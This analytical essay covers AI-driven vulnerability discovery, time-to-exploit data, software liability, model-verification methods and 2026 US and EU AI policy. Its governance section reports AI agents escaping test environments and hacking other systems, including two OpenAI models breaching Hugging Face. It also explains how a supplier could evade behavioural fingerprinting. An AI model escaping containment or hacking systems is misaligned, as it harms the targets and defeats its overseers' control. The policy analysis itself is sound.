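| 2023 | 5.3 | 42% | 127 | 505 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 48% | 53 | 620 |
| 2025 | 0.0 | 54% | 21 | 483 |
| 2026 | 0.0 | 68% | 2.4 | 44 |

Most of the fall in the median came before AI could have contributed much. The median was already down to 68 days for flaws from 2021, and ChatGPT didn't appear until November 2022. AI may well have sped up exploitation since then, but the clock can't separate AI's effect from other causes, and Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* calls the effect hard to quantify.

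The early figures are probably also too high. Jericho, a blogger who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, points out in *Zero Day Clock* that hardly anyone kept systematic records of exploited flaws in 2018. For flaws in CISA's catalogue, the clock's guide uses the date when CISA added the flaw, but the catalogue only began in November 2021. A flaw from early 2018 that attackers exploited within a week could therefore appear to have taken more than three years. CISA supplies too few of the dates to explain the whole fall, but a separate series from Google and its security firm Mandiant also suggests that the clock starts too high. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) gives their figures as 63 days in 2018–19 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. They measure from the release of a patch, so the two series aren't directly comparable. Both show exploitation getting faster,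 but Google and Mandiant's fall from 63 days is much smaller than the clock's fall from 771.

Jericho mainly alleges that the site mixed up its dates. On one page, time to exploit ran from a CVE's disclosure to confirmed exploitation, and on another it ran from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. A CVE can also appear well after the flaw becomes public. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on 1 March, attackers exploit it on 10 March, and the CVE appears on 15 March. The clock would count this as a zero-day with a time to exploit of minus five days, although defenders had nine days' warning. Jericho thinks this helps explain why the clock showed 320 zero-days for 2024 while VulnDB had 89. He also objects that the clock leaves out exploited flaws with no CVE. Jericho works on a competing source of data and admits that he can't prove the skew without the clock's raw data,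 but his objection to the dates is sound.

The site now gives one definition, from CVE publication to confirmed exploitation, and lists publication delays among its limitations. It doesn't mention Jericho. The wording is better, but the problem with the dates remains because the site still uses the publication date.

The newest figures are also shaky because the data don't yet include flaws from 2026 that attackers won't exploit until next year, so the quick cases dominate. The mean for 2026 was 1.6 days when Jericho wrote, 2.4 days in the guide, and minus 23 hours by August, according to *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026). Missing cases can make the average negative, though Gerlach argues they can't. If attackers exploit one flaw three days before publication and another 200 days after, the mean is minus 3 days until the second case enters the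 data, and then 98.5 days.

The trend line deserves the least trust. The site's earlier method fitted an exponential decay curve to the yearly medians, and the site has projected a time to exploit of one minute by 2028. A curve of that kind, fitted to the table's medians by ordinary least squares, accounts for more than 98 percent of their variation. But it gives about five days for 2026, when the recorded median is zero, and doesn't reach one minute until about 2040. The fit is good almost entirely because of the large early medians, which are the least reliable.

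The clock also covers only about 1.5 percent of CVEs published since 2018, because it leaves out every flaw without confirmed exploitation. A median of zero means that when attackers do exploit a flaw, they usually start by the day it is published. Even so, they most likely won't exploit the next flaw a company hears about.

### What happened to the flaws found in 2026

Attackers have so far not exploited a larger share of known flaws, which one might expect them to do if AI mainly helped them. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reported that the share had stayed near 1.4 percent, which supports guests such as Jerry Gamblin who think the risk is fairly flat. But the number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total. At the same share, that means roughly twice as many exploited flaws, so a security team still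 has more urgent work than before.

There is also direct evidence of attackers using AI. In May, Resilient Cyber reported that Google had confirmed, with high confidence, that attackers used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor login, the first documented case of its kind. One case doesn't show how common such attacks are, but it does show that attackers as well as defenders can benefit from using AI to find vulnerabilities.

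Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April, is the largest public test of whether defenders can use a head start. Anthropic gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos, and also reports flaws to open-source maintainers itself. In Anthropic's public ledger, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). This supports Merritt's view that flaws are being found faster than they can be fixed.

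The ledger probably understates how many flaws have been fixed. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported as of 2 November, or about 12 percent rather than the ledger's 4 percent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already complained in September that Anthropic claimed 421 patches while its ledger showed 202. Between the two counts, Anthropic's total rose by 208 and the ledger's by only 15, so the ledger is a poor guide to the pace of fixing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual.

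Even by Anthropic's figures, most of the reported flaws are unfixed. Some don't need urgent attention. In Garrity's September comparison, Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3 percent of them those ratings. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the developers of the download tool curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. Checking possible flaws before reporting them is also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000.

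VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, so defenders seem to have found most of these flaws first. That advantage will shrink if attackers find the unfixed ones with their own models, as Provos expects. Some defenders also benefit much more than others. Mozilla could fix 271 bugs in one release, but a volunteer who maintains a library alone can't, and neither can make a company install the patch.

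### Hughes's position

Hughes mostly shares Epp's alarm. He signed the clock's call to action, and his Resilient Cyber article on it repeats the 771-day figure and the one-minute projection without the objections above. But he thinks "finding vulnerabilities has never been the hard part", and he cites research showing that organisations can fix only about 10 percent of new vulnerabilities a month, so he considers it useless to tell them to patch faster. He wants them to concentrate on flaws that attackers are exploiting or could reach in a running system. This advice fits the 1.4 percent figure better than it fits the clock, which seems to make every flaw urgent.

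Hughes argues in "Vulnpocalypse" that defenders can move first, but may have only months to do so. Software companies weigh fixes against new features and revenue, while attackers have no competing priorities. He expected things to get "a whole lot worse" in the near term. He became more sceptical of the models that spring. After Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, found that only one of five vulnerabilities Mythos had reported was real, and that it was minor, Hughes called Mythos's ability "real but substantially overhyped". Stenberg had closed curl's bug bounty in January because of AI-generated reports of made-up vulnerabilities, but later credited other AI-assisted tools with helping to fix over 100 bugs.

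Hughes doubts that the attackers' advantage has to last. If AI could test patches quickly and cheaply, he argues, defenders would get the kind of clear feedback that Epp says attackers already have. But a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program worked, and some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The six flaws were deliberately hard, so the models would probably do better on routine ones. For flaws like these, though, a passing test gives a defender much weaker evidence of success than a working exploit gives an attacker.

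## Who should answer for AI systems

When attackers exploit an unfixed flaw, the company running the software usually bears the loss, because licence terms let the maker disclaim liability. AI agents make it even harder to say who is responsible. At a House hearing on 4 June 2026, Representative Delia Ramirez asked who would be responsible under current law if an autonomous security system wrongly classifies a city's water network as compromised, shuts off access and causes a failure. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said he didn't know, according to the transcript by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

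Hughes's guests variously propose holding software makers liable, regulating results, requiring proof of which model is running, or assigning responsibility inside the organisation that uses it.

### Making software makers responsible

Jack Cable helped design CISA's Secure by Design initiative, which pressed software vendors to take responsibility for security instead of leaving it to their customers. He now runs Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code. The notes for his April 2026 interview, Resilient Cyber's *AI and the Future of Secure Coding*, list liability, mandatory disclosure and the risk of too much or too little regulation as topics, but don't give his conclusions. According to a summary of *The Product Security Imperative*, a conference talk by Cable (2025), he wanted to shift liability from users to manufacturers.

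Cable's reason is that attackers mostly exploit kinds of flaw the industry has known about for decades. At the June hearing he said that even Mythos was finding buffer overflows, which date from 1972. (In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a stretch of memory than fits there, which may let an attacker overwrite the memory next to it.) He also said that 13 percent of the agent-written code changes Corridor sees contain a vulnerability, and that giving agents the right security context at the planning stage cuts vulnerabilities by 60 percent. Corridor sells that kind of guidance, and Cable didn't explain how it measured the effect. But if the figure is roughly right, it strengthens the case for liability, since it is hard to excuse a vendor for skipping a precaution that is cheap and works.

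Jim Dempsey, a cybersecurity lawyer and another guest, has proposed how such a law might work. As Hughes explains, Dempsey would set a minimum standard based on flaws that attackers routinely exploit, and would protect vendors from lawsuits under a safe harbour if they follow a sound development process. A vendor that ships every router with the same default password would fall below the minimum, while one that followed the process but missed an obscure flaw would probably be protected.

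This works less well for Ramirez's water system. Its code might contain no known type of flaw, because the failure was in the model's judgement. A court would have to decide how often a security agent may be wrong before it counts as defective, and it couldn't get that threshold from a list of coding errors.

The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for holding companies liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions, but Lawfare remarked that one would normally assume the idea had died under the next administration. The European Union has gone further by extending its product liability law to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Risky Business' *The EU Throws a Hand Grenade on Software Liability* notes that the law protects people rather than companies, so a resident hurt by the water failure might have a claim that the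 utility would lack.

Cable made three recommendations to Congress, none of them a liability law. He wanted the government and its contractors to use AI coding tools with mandatory security guardrails, and federal support for American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also proposed a multi-billion-dollar non-profit to rewrite critical open-source software. The non-profit would cover a gap in any liability scheme, because a volunteer who gives code away has no sales revenue to pay damages from.

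### Regulating outcomes

Sergej Epp and Hughes discussed a less prescriptive approach in March 2026. According to the notes for *Before the Breach*, the EU risks regulating AI so heavily that it hampers defenders while attackers ignore the rules, and the United States risks removing the only pressure on vendors to answer for their products. The notes present outcome-based regulation as a possible compromise but don't specify which outcomes a regulator would measure.

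Suppose one vendor has every required policy on file but takes 40 days to fix a flaw that attackers are exploiting, while another has little paperwork and takes three days. A rule about procedures would favour the first vendor, and a rule about results would favour the second. A rule about results suits repair times because vendors fix flaws often enough for a regulator to see a pattern. It doesn't suit rare disasters, because a careless water utility could go ten years without an incident, and the regulator could judge its results only after the damage was done. Attackers also exploit so few flaws that a vendor with bad habits may escape attack by luck.

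Events since March have only partly matched the contrast between Europe and America. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the AI Act had, since 2 August, allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July.

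The first big use of the new powers may be a response to actual break-ins, which is close to what Epp and Hughes seem to want. It doesn't yet show whether the Act hampers defenders. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the law, in which case the Act would be too weak here.

American deregulation is also less complete than the notes suggest. Ramirez told the hearing that Illinois lawmakers had just passed a bill requiring outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and that New York and California already had laws requiring AI companies to disclose safety measures and report incidents. The federal government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models about seven weeks before the EU's new powers began, a step Hughes opposed.

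### Proving which model is running

None of these rules is easy to enforce if the user doesn't know what is in the system. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber discussed AI bills of materials with Hughes in July 2025. In *Creating AIBOMs to Extend SBOMs for AI Transparency*, he argues that a list of ordinary software components isn't enough. A model's behaviour also depends on its training data, architecture and any later fine-tuning, and users can see almost none of this. Helen Oakley, an earlier guest, co-led a CISA working group on the subject, according to Resilient Cyber.

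An AIBOM is most useful when something goes wrong upstream. If researchers find that someone has tampered with a public dataset, a hospital with good AIBOMs can search them for the dataset's name and learn that two of its 30 AI products used it. Without AIBOMs, the hospital has to write to every supplier and wait for replies.

The obstacle is that suppliers and customers haven't agreed what an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) should contain. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) describes 48 "minimum elements" from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, which say the elements are not mandatory. Some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two suppliers could fill them in differently. Even software names have proved hard to standardise. The AI Act requires documentation on training data and system design but not an AIBOM as such. Friedman and Leiserson support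 AIBOMs and want a smaller common core of elements that companies can produce now.

Even a perfect AIBOM is a statement by the supplier, so it can't show that the model now running is the one listed. Manish Shah of Project VAIL wants to solve this problem. Audible's notes for his April 2026 interview describe an industry that relies on contractual promises about which model is running. A supplier could swap in a cheaper model, or build on a Chinese one that the customer has prohibited, and the customer might never notice.

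Shah's first technique is behavioural fingerprinting. The tester sends a model a set of prompts, records how it tends to respond, and later compares a running system with that record. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It can also flag models derived from a known family, such as the Chinese DeepSeek or Qwen, because a fine-tuned model usually keeps some of the original's response patterns.

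A fingerprint gives a probability, though, and a supplier that wants to cheat can lower it. If the supplier sends one request in 20 to a cheaper model, 50 test prompts have about an 8 percent chance of missing that model. Even when some prompts reach it, two or three odd answers may look like ordinary variation. A supplier that can recognise the test prompts can also send them to the right model. A test loose enough to recognise a heavily altered derivative of a model will also flag more unrelated models.

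Independent research suggests that the method can detect careless substitution but not substitution by someone determined to hide it. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that output from 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models differed statistically from the output of Meta's published weights. Compression, a software change or a different model could explain the difference. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that subtle or adaptive substitutions are hard to detect from text output alone. Neither paper tested VAIL's product.

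Shah's other technique, a zero-knowledge proof, is much stronger. The supplier first publishes a commitment to a model's weights, a kind of digital seal that doesn't reveal them. It can then supply each answer with a mathematical proof that the sealed model produced it from the given input. The customer checks the proof without seeing the weights. A supplier can't pass by behaving well only during tests, because each proof covers only one answer.

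Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so proving every answer from a large model is much harder than proving an occasional one. VAIL developed its system, ZkTorch, with researchers at the University of Illinois. According to the notes, ZkTorch is practical for large generative models, but the notes include no time or price per answer.

A proof also establishes only that a particular computation took place, not that the decision was sensible or that the training data were clean. It could confirm that the water utility's agent was running the agreed model when it shut off access, which would help a court rule out a secret substitution. The customer still needs an AIBOM for information about the training data, and has to trust that it is accurate.

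### Governing inside the organisation

Someone in the organisation must still decide whether to use the system. Walter Haydock, founder of StackAware, helps companies with this decision, and his interview covered AI governance frameworks and certifications, according to Resilient Cyber. Two common examples are the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard against which companies can be certified. For ISO certification, an auditor checks that the company assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews them regularly.

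This would give Ramirez at least part of her answer, because a certified utility should be able to name the person responsible for the agent. But she wouldn't know whether the agent was safe, because a company can follow a careful process and still accept a risk it should have refused.

According to Audible, Richa Kaul (spelled Gual in the show notes), chief executive of Complyance, objects to audits that rely on samples, snapshots and companies' own statements. Her point about samples is a good one. If 20 of a company's 2,000 accounts lack two-factor login, an auditor who checks 25 at random has a 78 percent chance of missing all 20, while software that checks every account would find them.

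Kaul wants AI agents to go much further by reviewing evidence, assessing suppliers and drafting policies. An ordinary script would do for two-factor login. Agents are more useful for reading a supplier's 80-page security report, but they can also misread it. A company that uses one agent to write a policy and a similar one to check compliance may repeat the same mistake in both places. According to the notes, it is important for customers to be able to see an agent's reasoning, and automation needn't lower standards. The notes include no error rates to support the second claim.

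Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, describes "humans as the accountability API". An API is the interface through which one program makes requests of another, so in Levy's comparison a person is the fixed point to which anyone can direct questions about responsibility. The idea has force because a model can't be fired, sued or imprisoned. But a person can accept responsibility without having much control. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts let a plainly dangerous command through. If the water utility's engineer has to approve 200 actions a shift, putting the engineer's name on the fatal one mostly identifies someone to blame. It would be fairer to hold the manager who designed the job responsible.

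### Hughes on the June executive order

Hughes turned to government policy on 3 June 2026, the day after President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets deadlines for federal agencies but makes participation voluntary for AI companies. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

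In Resilient Cyber's *The Vulnpocalypse Won't Wait for Interagency* (2026), Hughes argues that this voluntary arrangement is too slow and too narrow. He calls 30 days "a little silly" because organisations take a median of 43 days to fix vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting. He adds that a voluntary system can't compel a developer to submit a model. He also acknowledges that a longer wait would hurt the companies' business and that regulation can create bad incentives. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

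Comparing 30 days with 43 is a little misleading, because the 30 days are only the government's share of the head start. Suppose the government gets a model on 1 September, trusted partners get it on 1 October and everyone else gets it on 1 December. The partners have two months, longer than the median repair time. But the order sets no minimum for the partners' period, so a developer could give them only a week. Hughes's worry is justified, though the missing minimum is a better reason for it than the 30-day limit.

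Hughes doubted that agencies could set up the order's clearinghouse for coordinating vulnerability repairs in 30 days, a deadline he called "aspirational at best". The clearinghouse launched in July as Gold Eagle, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, so the government came closer to the deadline than he expected. His larger fear was that it would exist mainly on paper, and the launch doesn't show whether he was right. By 12 June, CISA had also issued a directive on prioritising vulnerabilities, which Hughes welcomed as a move from "compliance theater" to real risk management.

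Hughes mistakenly writes that the June order requires a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order doesn't mention such a task force, which was created by an earlier order in December 2025. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing laws against people who use AI to break into computers. As Hughes notes, this leaves open how the law should treat an agent's autonomy and delegated authority. It also wouldn't help with the water failure, because nobody in that case set out to commit a crime.

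### Restricting the strongest models

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts that ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over cyber risk. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes the step as an export control. It was consistent with the text of the order, which did not create a licensing power but left existing ones in place, though it made the policy look much less voluntary.

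Hughes responded on 23 June with Resilient Cyber's *Cybersecurity's Friendly Fire Problem*. He compares the decision to a company that bans a popular tool and later finds its staff using it through personal accounts. In his view, the staff keep using the tool, but the company can no longer see how. He applies this to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that month. Anyone with the right hardware can run it privately, with no provider monitoring them, and train away its safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign against about 30 targets in September 2025 because the attackers were using Claude on Anthropic's own systems. Hughes concludes that a ban deprives defenders of their best tools while attackers switch to models that nobody monitors. He concedes that cost and the wish to keep data at home would push companies towards open weights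 even without a ban.

By 2 July Fable 5 was available again. Hughes returned to the subject on 8 July in "How America Talked Itself Into Chinese Open Source AI", repeating in the subtitle that restriction "hurts defenders more than attackers". News of the Hugging Face break-in came two weeks later. Sherman points out that an American model carried out the attack and a Chinese open-source model helped the defence. The case illustrates Hughes's point well that defenders need models they can access.

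His argument depends heavily on the claim that attackers "already have equivalent capabilities", which official tests don't support. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind a publicly available American model, and Mythos was stronger still. A later US–UK government analysis, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, found the top Chinese models "significantly behind" the top American ones in offensive cyber ability. Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body for frontier AI companies, told the June hearing that the gap between leading American and foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6.

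The best case for restricting access is that a few months could be valuable. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos by sharing it with roughly 50 large companies instead of releasing it. Representative Seth Magaziner told the hearing that large banks had used Mythos to find thousands of vulnerabilities they hadn't known about, and that the damage could have been "incredible" if attackers had got the model first. He saw no reason to trust that the next developer would be as careful, and favoured mandatory vetting. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that Anthropic opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models but wants mandatory safety testing before the release of any sufficiently capable model, wherever it comes from.

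Cable disagreed with Magaziner and was glad the June order was voluntary. He said wide access would let defenders use the models before adversaries could exploit the flaws. He added that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind, so it was better to rebuild weak software now. Sandra Joyce of Google gave his argument some support when she testified that a criminal group had already used AI to develop an exploit without access to the newest models.

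Distinguishing between giving defenders a model first and denying it to everyone resolves much of this dispute. The June shutdown denied it to everyone, and Hughes's criticism of that is convincing. But only three weeks earlier he had called the reasoning behind early access for defenders "sound", and he is wrong to treat open weights as making such access pointless. Four months is long enough for a well-run company to fix the flaws it finds, though many of those Mythos found in open-source software were still unfixed after seven months.

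Early access has drawbacks that neither Hughes nor Magaziner discusses at length. Guariglia warned the hearing that it could favour companies on good terms with the administration and leave the rest exposed. He also feared that agencies would keep some of the flaws they found for spying, as the NSA did with EternalBlue, an exploit that later leaked and caused enormous damage. The order does not require agencies to disclose such flaws to the software's maker.

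Mandatory testing would bind the American companies that now choose whether to cooperate, but it would do much less about a foreign laboratory that publishes its models' weights. The Chinese company Moonshot announced in July that it would release the weights of its Kimi K3 model on the 27th, according to Lawfare. The US–UK analysis found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. A regulator could keep such a model out of American products, but it couldn't recall copies attackers had already downloaded.
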